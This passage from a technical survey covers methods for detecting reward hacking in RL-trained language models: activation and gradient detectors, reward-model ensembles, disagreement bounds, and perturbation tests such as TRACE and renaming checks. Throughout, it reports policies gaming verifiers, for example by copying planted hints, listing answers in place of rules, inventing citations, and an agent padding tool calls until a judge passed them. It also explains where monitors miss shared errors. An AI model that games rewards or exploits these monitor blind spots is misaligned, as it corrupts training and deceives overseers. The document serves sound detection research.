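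GRIFT did best on every task among the methods used with the loophole present, but it beat TRACE by only about nine problems out of 440 on maths and seven out of 230 on logic. The quality of the selected data is stronger evidence for GRIFT. On maths, 88% of the responses GRIFT chose passed the test with wrong hints, compared with 71% of those TRACE chose. GRIFT is slow, though. The paper reports an average of 2.8 minutes per response, so checking 1,000 responses one at a time would take almost two days.

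### Detectors that learn from labelled hacks

Other internal detectors score much higher, but they learn from examples of hacking. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 133,009 labelled attempts at programming problems. When combined with simple features of the finished files, it had a 99.7% chance of ranking an attempted shortcut as more suspicious than an honest attempt at the same problem. Most of these shortcuts were deliberate responses to prompts that permitted cheating, and many involved editing the tests. A developer who already has thousands of examples of a hack can use such a detector, but it depends on labels.

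*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its classifiers using a benign model and a model fine-tuned entirely on reward hacking, then tests them on models trained on mixtures of benign and reward-hacking data. Adversarial reward auditing, described in the survey by Wang and colleagues, trains a second network on the reward model's hidden representations to separate genuine quality from exploits.

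| Detector | What it reads | Examples of hacking it needs |
|---|---|---|
| MOP | InfoRM's bottleneck | none |
| Energy loss | the policy's last layer | none |
| GRIFT | the policy's gradients | judgements on 32 responses per checkpoint |
| Adversarial reward auditing | the reward model's hidden layer | examples of exploits |
| Activation classifiers | the policy's hidden layers | a model trained to hack, or many labelled attempts |

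### Are hacked responses really outliers?

MOP depends on the assumption that hacked responses lie far from the reference responses. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an argument for it. A proxy reward is useful because it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. A policy that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward has usually moved to behaviour that is rare under the reference policy, where the correlation no longer holds. In the motorway simulation, for example, the hacked policy stops on the slip road indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do.

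But a strong correlation can have exceptions in the reference data. A policy that can't solve a multiple-choice question may guess even before any reinforcement learning. In one sample of logic responses from the GRIFT experiments, 226 of 258 were already hacks at training step 5, although the researchers attribute this imbalance to how they built the dataset. The hacked responses averaged 441 words and the honest ones 431, so length barely distinguished them. Shortcuts in code can also be present from the start. Jiang and colleagues found them in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts by a model with a neutral prompt. Training could make such responses far more common while each one still resembles the reference data.

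MOP is poorly suited to detecting this because it counts extreme responses and misses small shifts that affect every response. Suppose training moves every response by half a standard deviation in one of 128 uncorrelated dimensions. The average D² rises only from 128 to 128.25, and the share of flagged responses barely changes. But the average of 1,000 responses would lie almost 16 standard errors from the reference average. A developer could easily detect the shift by comparing averages, but honest learning would cause shifts like this too.

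Honest learning can also produce real outliers. The Mahalanobis distance ignores direction, so a response that is five standard deviations better than average on some feature is as far out as one that is five standard deviations worse. InfoRM's experiments limited responses to 512 tokens, so they couldn't show how far out long, honest reasoning would be. Energy loss has a milder version of this problem, since even normal responses from trained policies generally had higher energy loss than the reference policy's.

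An outlier test also can't use information that the reward model has discarded. InfoRM keeps features that help predict its training labels, even misleading ones, and drops the rest. If annotators never checked citations, training does little to make the encoder record whether a cited medical trial exists. An answer with invented trials could then have nearly the same s as one with real trials, and so nearly the same score and the same distance from the reference responses. Both the reward model and the detector would miss the invented trials.

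## Does disagreement between reward models reveal reward hacking?

A second reward model, trained separately, might keep the information about citations that the first one discarded, and so give the invented trials a lower score. Disagreement-based estimators depend on such differences, so they can catch a hack that one reward model scores too highly, but they miss a hack that every model in the group overscores equally. Experiments with groups of reward models have produced both kinds of hack.

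### Two networks and their errors

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues reported that when two networks are trained on the same data with different random seeds, the rate at which they disagree on ordinary test data can be close to their error rate. They attribute this to a form of calibration that applies to a whole collection of networks.

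Suppose a developer trains a thousand networks that differ only in their random seeds. For a certain group of photographs, 80% of the networks answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". The collection is calibrated if 80% of those photographs do show cats. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two randomly chosen networks give different answers with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.32. If the two numbers match for every such group, the overall disagreement rate equals the overall error rate, and the developer can measure disagreement without labels.

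Without calibration, the disagreement rate can differ from the error rate. If only half of the photographs show cats, the error rises to 50% but the disagreement stays at 32%. If all thousand networks answer "cat", they never disagree, whatever the photographs show.

Calibration often fails after a distribution shift, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, describes a pattern that can partly make up for this. For many shifts, plotting networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data gives close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of networks then follows nearly the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

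For example, suppose pairs of networks that agree on 90% of the old data agree on 70% of the new data, and pairs that agree on 80% of the old data agree on 55% of the new. Each point lost on the old data costs 1.5 points on the new. A network with 85% accuracy on the old data should then have about 62.5% on the new. (In practice, the researchers rescale the percentages before fitting the line.)

The method assumes that accuracy follows a line. Baek and colleagues observed that when it doesn't, agreement usually doesn't either, which gives the developer some warning. But they observed this under natural and artificial distribution shifts, where nothing was searching for inputs that all the networks get wrong.

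### Searching for the worst critic

A developer can also search for the model that disagrees most. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used this idea to derive an upper limit on a classifier's error. For a classifier h and any other classifier h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data

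If h′ always gave the true label, Δ would be exactly the increase in h's error. Nobody has the true labels for the new data, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic in their place. The critic is a second classifier that agrees with h on the old data as much as possible and disagrees with it on the new data as much as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, then

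error on new data ≤ error on old data + Δ(h, critic) + an allowance for sampling

Suppose h has an error of 10% on the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of the old data and 29% of the new. The discrepancy is 25 points. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the allowance for 99% confidence is 3.4 points, so the error on the new data is at most 10 + 25 + 3.4 = 38.4%.

The critic must be simple. Otherwise it could disagree with h on every new example, and the limit would always be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear functions of the features or logits that h already computes. They therefore assume that the true labels are no worse for h than the worst critic of this kind.

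They tested the limit on shifts from 11 image datasets. The table compares the limit with two confidence-based estimators. An estimate counts as safe if the true error does not exceed it.

| Method | Safe estimates | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 10.6 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30% | 6.7 points |
| Critic using h's logits | 99% | 15.0 points |
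| Critic using h's features | 100% | 28.1 points |
| Critic using h's logits, no sampling allowance | 76% | 8.3 points |

The critic's limit was almost always safe but rather loose. The table leaves out networks trained to represent old and new data alike, for which only 75% of the limits from the logits were safe. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this weakness, since a critic that can't tell old data from new can't agree with the network on one and disagree on the other.

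To apply the method to reward hacking, a developer would train a second reward model to agree with the first on the labelled preference pairs and disagree with it on the policy's current responses. A large discrepancy on those responses would show that the preference data do not rule out the first reward model being badly wrong.

The main difficulty is the assumption about the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg defend it by pointing out that nobody chose the new data to defeat this particular classifier, and they note that a worst-case shift would give exactly 0% accuracy. An optimiser can push a reward model's accuracy quite close to 0%, as with the long lists of warnings that the model wrongly prefers in every comparison. The critic would also miss errors that the reward model misses, such as invented citations, because it uses the same features.

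### Monitoring with small batches

Training a new critic for every batch of data is expensive, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep the original training data. D3M, a monitor introduced by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, needs neither. It works in three steps:

1. Train the classifier with a final layer that produces a distribution over logits, so that sampling from it gives many slightly different sets of predictions.
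2. Before deployment, draw many small batches of held-out data. For each batch, sample alternative predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's main predictions.
3. After deployment, calculate the same maximum for each new batch. Raise an alarm if it exceeds 90% of the recorded values.

This approximates a search for models that fit the training data as well as the classifier does but differ from it on new data. If nothing has changed, about 10% of batches should cause a false alarm. The table shows how often D3M detected shifts that had lowered accuracy.

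| Data | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, newly collected | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |

Detectron, an older method that trains new disagreeing models on each batch, detected 83%, 96% and 82% of the shifts with 50 examples. D3M was also less stable. On the heart disease records, its detection rates had standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points across ten runs.

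D3M can also ignore a harmless shift, which is a more unusual strength. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then tested it on later records in half-year blocks. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and similar tests, by contrast, respond to any change in the data.

The theory behind D3M is weaker than these results. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but their relation to the labels doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the classifier's error has risen, some plausible alternative model must disagree with it more than before. Using disagreement as an alarm requires the converse, that greater disagreement means greater error. They derive this only when disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the size of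 the shift and ε is the classifier's original error. But a shift of size κ can't change any disagreement rate by more than κ, so the condition is never met. The evidence that extra disagreement indicates extra error is therefore experimental.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that their sampled predictions mostly agreed with the main one, because only the final layer varied. They had to add randomness to get useful differences. Reward model developers have run into the same lack of variety.

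### Early ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs a developer combines. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built an ensemble of reward models from copies of one pretrained language model. They gave each copy a randomly initialised final layer, then fine-tuned the copy on human comparisons of summaries. For each copy, they ignored a random half of the comparisons and counted the other half twice.

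To test whether disagreement indicated error, they trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, treated its probabilities as correct, and trained the ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

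Gleave and Irving also used disagreement within the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. Reward models trained on the comparisons with the most disagreement were no more accurate than those trained on random ones. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. The ensemble's averaged probabilities were well calibrated on summaries from the original dataset.

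A year later, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reported much better results using ensembles to prevent hacking. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Most ensembles had five members, trained on the same data with different seeds. The researchers also ran versions in which 25% of the training labels were wrong, to simulate the frequent disagreement among human annotators.

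They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between members. The table applies these rules to invented scores, with a multiple of one half.

| Response | Scores from five members | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fools one member | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
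| Fools all five | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean ranks the answer that only one reward model overrates above the honest answer, and the other two rules don't. All three rules rank the answer that every model overrates above the honest one.

With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation for n up to 12,500, but averaging the members' scores led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which lowered the final score considerably. A fourth ensemble member helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

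The variance between members during reinforcement learning is the most relevant measurement for detection. When the policy optimised the mean, this variance almost tripled. With noisy labels, it started higher and rose about 2.5 times. With noisy labels and a variance penalty in the reward, it rose by only about 20%. This difference doesn't distinguish hacking from ordinary learning, because the penalty suppresses variance whatever its cause.

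The design also favours ensembles. The gold model's labels were correct by definition and the added noise was random, so the training data contained none of the systematic mistakes that human annotators might share, such as a preference for a confident tone.

### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* and got a more mixed result. To test Gleave and Irving's suspicion, they pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

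On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. Each model also scored its own choices higher than the other models did, and models with different pretraining scored them lowest.

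These differences grew during reinforcement learning on the summarisation task. When the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy, the reward models' rankings of them became less similar as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. Part of this change could be harmless, because if training makes the five summaries more alike in quality, small differences between reward models are enough to reorder them.

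Ensembles were more effective when their members differed in pretraining. In best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, summaries selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons on average. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for one whose members differed in pretraining. A still larger reward model judged these comparisons, but it was trained on the same human data as the members and may have shared some of their errors. In reinforcement learning, a separate language-model judge revealed more hacking than the larger reward model did.

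Eisenstein and colleagues then looked through the outputs by hand for changes that the ensembles had failed to prevent. The table shows their findings for policies trained against the more diverse ensemble, which averages five differently pretrained reward models.

| Task | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Answers from an assistant | Share written as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data |
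| Summaries of Reddit posts | Length doubled |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Amount of text copied from the post doubled |
| News summaries trained for factual accuracy | Length fell rapidly |
| News summaries trained for factual accuracy | Share containing numbers fell rapidly |

Policies trained against individual ensemble members changed in the same directions. Policies trained against three of the five members produced lists about 50% of the time, the same rate as with the full ensemble. A short summary without numbers contains few claims that could be wrong, so every member gave it a high accuracy score, even if it left out most of what a reader would want.

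The human labels explain some of these hacks better than others. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimisation greatly exaggerated both preferences. But they showed no detectable preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are reasonably good near the boundary between good and bad responses but too low far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where all the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

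In the summarisation results, the reward models' rankings diverged during training, so a monitor of average disagreement might have raised an alarm. But all the models rewarded the doubled length, so an engineer who inspected only the summaries with the most disagreement might have missed it.

### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab give two formulas that account for both the gains and the failures. Suppose J judges score responses to a prompt. Each judge's error has variance s², and the errors of two judges have an average correlation of ρ. Disagreement means the variance of the judges' scores around their average for a given response. If the judges are equally lenient on the prompt, then

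error variance of the average score = s² · (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

expected disagreement = s² · (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J

The variance of the sum of J errors is the total of J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J², which gives the first formula. The second formula is s² minus the first, because each judge's error is the error in the average plus the judge's own distance from the average.

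For four judges with s = 1, the two quantities move in opposite directions as the correlation rises:

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the error variance of the average increases by 48%, while disagreement falls by 80%. An engineer watching only the disagreement would think the ensemble had become more reliable.

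The last column gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). This number can't exceed 1/ρ. When the correlation ρ is 0.5, the average of a thousand judges is less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

A rise in disagreement is also ambiguous, because the average may have become more accurate or less accurate. In the row with a correlation of 0.9, disagreement is 0.075. If the correlation fell to 0.5, disagreement would rise fivefold to 0.375, and the average would become more accurate, with an error variance of 0.625. If the correlation stayed at 0.9 and every judge's error variance rose from 1 to 5, disagreement would also rise to 0.375, but the error variance of the average would be 4.625, more than seven times as large as in the first case.

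Judges can also disagree because some are more lenient than others. If one judge scores every response to a prompt one point too high and another scores every response one point too low, the two-judge panel's disagreement rises by 1, but this difference gives the policy nothing to exploit. A developer can remove the effect by subtracting each judge's average score on a prompt before comparing the judges.

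After this correction, disagreement measures only the errors that averaging reduces. The policy can still exploit the error that the models share, and no statistic computed from the scores alone can reveal it. Afrin and Shihab's limit on how much error a search among candidate responses can exploit likewise depends on the variance of the average, not on disagreement.

### How independent are real judges?

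Afrin and Shihab also estimated these quantities for real reward models. One audit used a panel of four: two DeBERTa models, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It used a Llama-family reward model from outside the panel as a proxy for true quality. Two small language models generated the responses.

The four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.56 by the formula for equal judges. The panel still helped when the team used it to choose the best of 32 responses. It overrated the chosen response by less than one DeBERTa model did, by 0.80 instead of 1.19 for one language model and by 0.69 instead of 1.27 for the other. The quality of the choice improved less, as the gap between the chosen response and the best one available shrank from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first language model and from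 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

The estimate of 1.5 effective judges depends on the Llama model's scores, which contain errors. If those errors are independent of the panel's, subtracting the scores makes them look like an error that all four judges share, and the true number is higher than 1.5. If the Llama model shares a bias with the panel, the subtraction hides that bias, and the true number is lower.

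A second audit avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models scored them. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining the scores, including the mean, the lowest score, a penalty for disagreement and *CARE*. On 120 test problems, the results were as follows:

| Rule | Correct solutions chosen |
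|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| *CARE* | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on error covariance | 13 |

None of the differences from the plain mean was statistically reliable. Every rule failed to pick a correct solution for most of the 44 problems that had at least one. The lack of reliable differences is weak evidence that the rules are equally good, because only 3% of all the solutions were correct and a test with 120 problems could easily miss a modest difference. On average across all possible panels, five judges chose slightly better solutions than single judges did and overrated their choices by less.

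In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab also trained policies on preference pairs selected for high disagreement. The pilot used only three random seeds, too few to show a benefit or rule one out. All these audits scored responses from fixed language models, so they don't show how the correlation between judges changes while a policy trains against the judges.

### The argument for larger and more varied ensembles

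If the members' errors are unbiased, adding members does solve the problem in the limit. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved this using the exact solution of the usual objective with a KL penalty. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Errors in the reward therefore have an exponential effect. With β = 0.1, a response that the reward overrates by 0.5 gets a weight e⁵, or about 148, times what it should have. If only one of five ensemble members makes this mistake, their average overrates the response by 0.1, and the factor falls to e¹, or about 2.7. If all five make it, the factor is still 148.

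The theorem applies when each ensemble member is an independent draw from the same distribution of reward models, such as the possible results of repeated training runs. As the number of members n grows, the policy that is optimal for their average reward approaches, in true reward, the policy that is optimal for the distribution's average. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many members. The ensemble therefore approaches the best possible policy if the distribution's average equals the true reward for every response, but if all the training runs share a bias, it approaches the policy that is optimal for the biased reward.

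The theorem gives little guidance on how many ensemble members are enough. The gap also depends on a constant that grows exponentially as β shrinks. For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, this constant can reach almost five billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

Adding different kinds of members to an ensemble may help more than adding members of the same kind. More training runs from one pretrained model bring an ensemble closer to that model's biases. Runs from several pretrained models also average over some of those biases, which fits the rise from 87.3% to 90% in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. But their models shared an architecture and a source of text, and all were trained on the same human labels. The first audit by Afrin and Shihab doesn't show whether mixing model families helps, because both of its two-judge panels consisted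 of DeBERTa models. The second tested every combination of its five judges, including mixed ones, but its comparison of panel sizes averages over all panels of the same size and so doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. The Google and Writer models made nearly identical mistakes, so even judges built by different companies can't be assumed to be independent.

### What an engineer can conclude

For scores on a common scale, the two formulas have an exact counterpart for every single response:

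average squared error of the judges = squared error of their average + disagreement

Suppose four judges give a response scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores, is 5. Whatever the response's true quality is, the judges' squared errors must average at least 5. High disagreement that remains after correcting for leniency therefore proves that some judges are substantially wrong about the current responses.

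How serious the disagreement is depends on which score the policy optimises. If one of the four judges supplies the reward, the policy can exploit only that judge's errors, and the engineer should check whether that judge scores the responses higher than the others do. Some gap is normal, because selecting responses with a judge favours those it overrates. A gap that keeps growing while the other judges' scores stay flat or fall is much stronger evidence of hacking. If the policy optimises the average of all four, disagreement alone doesn't show whether the average of 5 is wrong.

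High disagreement doesn't prove that the policy is hacking. Reward models trained on short answers may give widely different scores to the first two-page solutions they receive, even if the solutions are correct. The reward is still unreliable on such responses, which is a good reason to collect labels for them.

Low disagreement shows only that no judge differs much from the others, and their average could still be wrong by any amount. Disagreement can help expose the policy that pads its guesses with two pages of plausible algebra if the algebra fools only some of the judges. If it fools all of them equally, that policy and the one that has learned to reason can both get high scores with almost no disagreement.

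## What can be learned by altering a response and scoring it again?

Altering a response can expose a flaw shared by every reward model in an ensemble. If all five models score answers higher for containing lists, their scores for an answer full of lists may agree, and comparing them won't reveal the bias. But all five scores will fall when someone rewrites the answer as plain paragraphs. If the lists added nothing useful, the drop shows that part of the original score came from the layout.

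Training allows more of these experiments than deployment does. A bank can change the income on a loan application and run its classifier again, but it can't observe what the same applicant would have submitted under different conditions. A developer controls both the evaluator and the policy, so as often as their computing budget allows, they can rescore a response after any change to its text, sample a new response to an altered prompt, or interrupt the policy halfway through its reasoning.

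### Observing and intervening

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a cheerful tone raises a reward model's scores. Comparing the average scores of cheerful and gloomy responses can mislead, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains. If the gloomy responses also contain more typing errors, the difference in averages includes the effect of those errors, and it could be large even if tone has no effect. Rewriting each gloomy response in a cheerful tone and scoring it again isolates the effect of tone, provided that nothing else changes.

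In practice, something else usually does. Language models that rewrite text also tend to correct typing errors, for example. When Reber and colleagues reversed the sentiment of responses and then reversed it back, the scores did not return to their original distribution. Their solution is to compare the first rewrite with the second, as in this invented example:

| Version | Tone | Typing errors | Score |
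|---|---|---|---|
| Original | gloomy | yes | 2.0 |
| Rewrite | cheerful | no | 3.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | gloomy | no | 3.0 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that a cheerful tone raises the score by 1.5 points, but one of those points comes from the corrected errors. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right figure, 0.5. Reber and colleagues prove that this method is correct on average if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction and if their effect on the score adds to the effect of everything else. A rewriter that lengthened cheerful versions but not gloomy ones would break the first assumption.

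### Why rescoring needs an outside assumption

Knowing what raises a score doesn't show whether the score is wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the ambiguity Afrin and Shihab found in judges' scores also applies to a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and possibly some incorrect ones. The full record of a training run, including every response, verdict and gradient, would look the same if all the accepted responses were correct. More verdicts from the same verifier, even on altered responses, don't resolve the ambiguity.

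Altered responses become informative once the developer adds some knowledge of the task. In one experiment, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. The model had seen examples of copying the hint before reinforcement learning began. By the end of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

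A developer could have found this flaw by changing the first digit of an accepted response and submitting it again. Both versions would pass, but the rules allow only one right answer, so at least one verdict must be wrong.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, applies similar reasoning to test its own verifier. It starts from action sequences known to be correct and changes them in ways known to preserve or destroy their correctness, so the correct label for each altered sequence is known. The paper also reports that, during reinforcement learning, an agent exploited the verifier by filling its tool calls with increasingly complex code until the judge inside the verifier wrongly passed them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for such flaws before training by fuzzing the verifier, which means bombarding it with test inputs. These checks can find a loophole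 that no policy has used yet. To find out whether a policy is using one, a developer has to experiment on the policy's own responses.

### Changing form and content separately

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, propose a test that separates the effect of a response's form from the effect of its content:

1. Make five versions of the response with a different form, for example by turning lists into paragraphs or removing headings. Keep the meaning the same and the length within 5%.
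2. Make five versions that keep the form but paraphrase the text or extract its main points.
3. Score every version with the same judge, and calculate the average fall in score for each set, Δ_form and Δ_content.
4. Calculate G = Δ_form / (Δ_form + Δ_content + ε), where ε is a small constant.
5. Flag the response if G exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6 using human labels. If more than 10% of a checkpoint's sampled responses exceed the threshold, intervene in the training.

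In one of the paper's two examples, a clear summary that the judge rated 8.1 and people rated 7.9 lost 0.08 points when its form changed and 0.15 when its content changed, so G was 0.35. In the other, a repetitive answer full of headings and bullet points, which the judge rated 8.2 and people rated 5.1, lost 0.31 points when its form changed but gained 0.12 when its content changed. That makes G about 1.6, although the paper states that G lies between 0 and 1. The formula gives misleading values when only one effect is negative. For example, a form effect of 0.10 and a content effect of −0.12 give a G of about −5, so the test would miss a response whose score depended on its form. Looking at the two effects separately would be safer.

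The content changes must also pass automatic checks that they preserve meaning, so they mostly test how wording affects the judge's score. A paraphrase should barely change a good judge's score, so Δ_content would be close to zero and even a trivial effect of form could trigger a flag. For example, if the effect of form is 0.02 and the effect of content is 0.01, G is 0.67. Deleting a step of the argument or reversing its conclusion would better test whether content affects the score.

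A large effect of form doesn't prove that the original score was too high, either. Akter and colleagues offer a proof that a high G implies overrating, but they overlook the possibility that the judge underrates the plain version. Suppose a well-laid-out answer and its plain version both deserve 8, but the judge gives the first 8 and the second 5. The effect of form is three points, even though the original score is right.

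### How well the stress test worked

The language-model experiments covered summarisation, instruction following, refusal of unsafe requests and long answers with citations. The researchers trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters against two judges, GPT-4 and the larger Llama model. Three people labelled each of 1,200 pairs of responses, and about 17% showed gaming.

The paper's headline figures are a precision of 74.2% (the share of flags that were right) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of hacks that were flagged). These match the results for summaries judged by GPT-4. In another table, precision and recall across all tasks are 71.7% and 75.2%. Only 3.2% of legitimate improvements triggered a false alarm, which is encouraging because the method has to distinguish hacking from learning. Testing each response took about 0.8 seconds, and monitoring added 2.1% to training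 time.

These figures are for the stress test combined with two other detectors. One of those two tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, so a run without human scores can't use it. Removing the stress test lowered the F1 score from 0.734 to 0.694, so the test improved detection modestly.

The reinforcement-learning results are even less informative about the stress test. The paper reports that the test achieved 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall across 15 games and simulated environments, while adding 4.2% to computation. Three experts labelled the 2,156 episodes used to measure precision and recall. But the appendices attribute these figures to six other detectors, as does an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). Two of the six compare the proxy reward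 with the true reward, so a developer without an oracle couldn't run them.

### What a list of superficial features leaves out

The stress test can only catch exploits that depend on features the developer thought to change. Akter and colleagues measured this by testing it alone on hacks that survive a change of layout, with 150 examples of each kind:

| Kind of hack | Share caught by the stress test alone |
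|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% |
| Agreeing with the user regardless of the facts | 11.7% |

An answer that cites invented medical trials still cites them after someone removes its bullet points.

Adding more features to the list would help, but developers don't know every feature to add. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still had the familiar biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence. It also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards certain answer orders, which a list of the familiar biases would have missed.

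*RewardExplainer* (2026) builds a list of candidate exploits from the reward model's own behaviour. It generates possible explanations for the scores of response pairs, then tests them on altered responses and discards those that fail. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it produced six candidate exploits. A developer could repeat this search on fresh responses during training, since the policy might later discover an exploit that is absent from early responses.

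### Renaming the objects in a task

For some tasks, logic guarantees that a particular change can't affect correctness. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) described a set of trains to language models and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checked whether the answer gave the right direction for each train, so a model could pass by listing the directions ("train 0 goes east") instead of finding a rule.

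To catch this, the researchers renamed every train and car, left the colours and other properties unchanged, and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list fails because it uses names, such as train 0, that no longer exist. The test needs no labels or language-model rewrites. It also caught lists that GPT-5 had disguised as rules.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps. In the run rewarded by the ordinary verifier, the scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the run rewarded by the check with new names, the gap stayed near zero.

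Comparing the two scores distinguishes learning from hacking better than KL divergence or disagreement can, because finding real rules raises both scores. But the comparison only detects answers that depend on names, and all the experiments used one family of logic puzzles. Essays and medical advice have no equally exact transformation.

### Cutting the reasoning short

TRACE alters the policy's reasoning instead of its finished answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less reasoning than solving the problem. A policy that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward without the working it writes. The method has four steps:

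1. Cut the written reasoning at several points.
2. At each cut, force the policy to give its final answer immediately. For mathematics, sample five answers.
3. Calculate the average proxy reward at each cut.
4. Plot this average against the share of the reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.

Here is an invented example with two responses that both earn full reward when complete:

| Share of reasoning kept | Honest solution | Copied answer |
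|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Area under the curve | 0.33 | 0.98 |

TRACE flags a response if its area exceeds the average for the policy before reinforcement learning. With a threshold of 0.4, it would flag only the copied answer.

The researchers trained models on tasks with planted loopholes:

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the verifier |
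|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | the problem number is the correct answer | any negative answer passes |
| Programming | the prompt includes a solution and an instruction not to use it | any program containing the word "else" passes |

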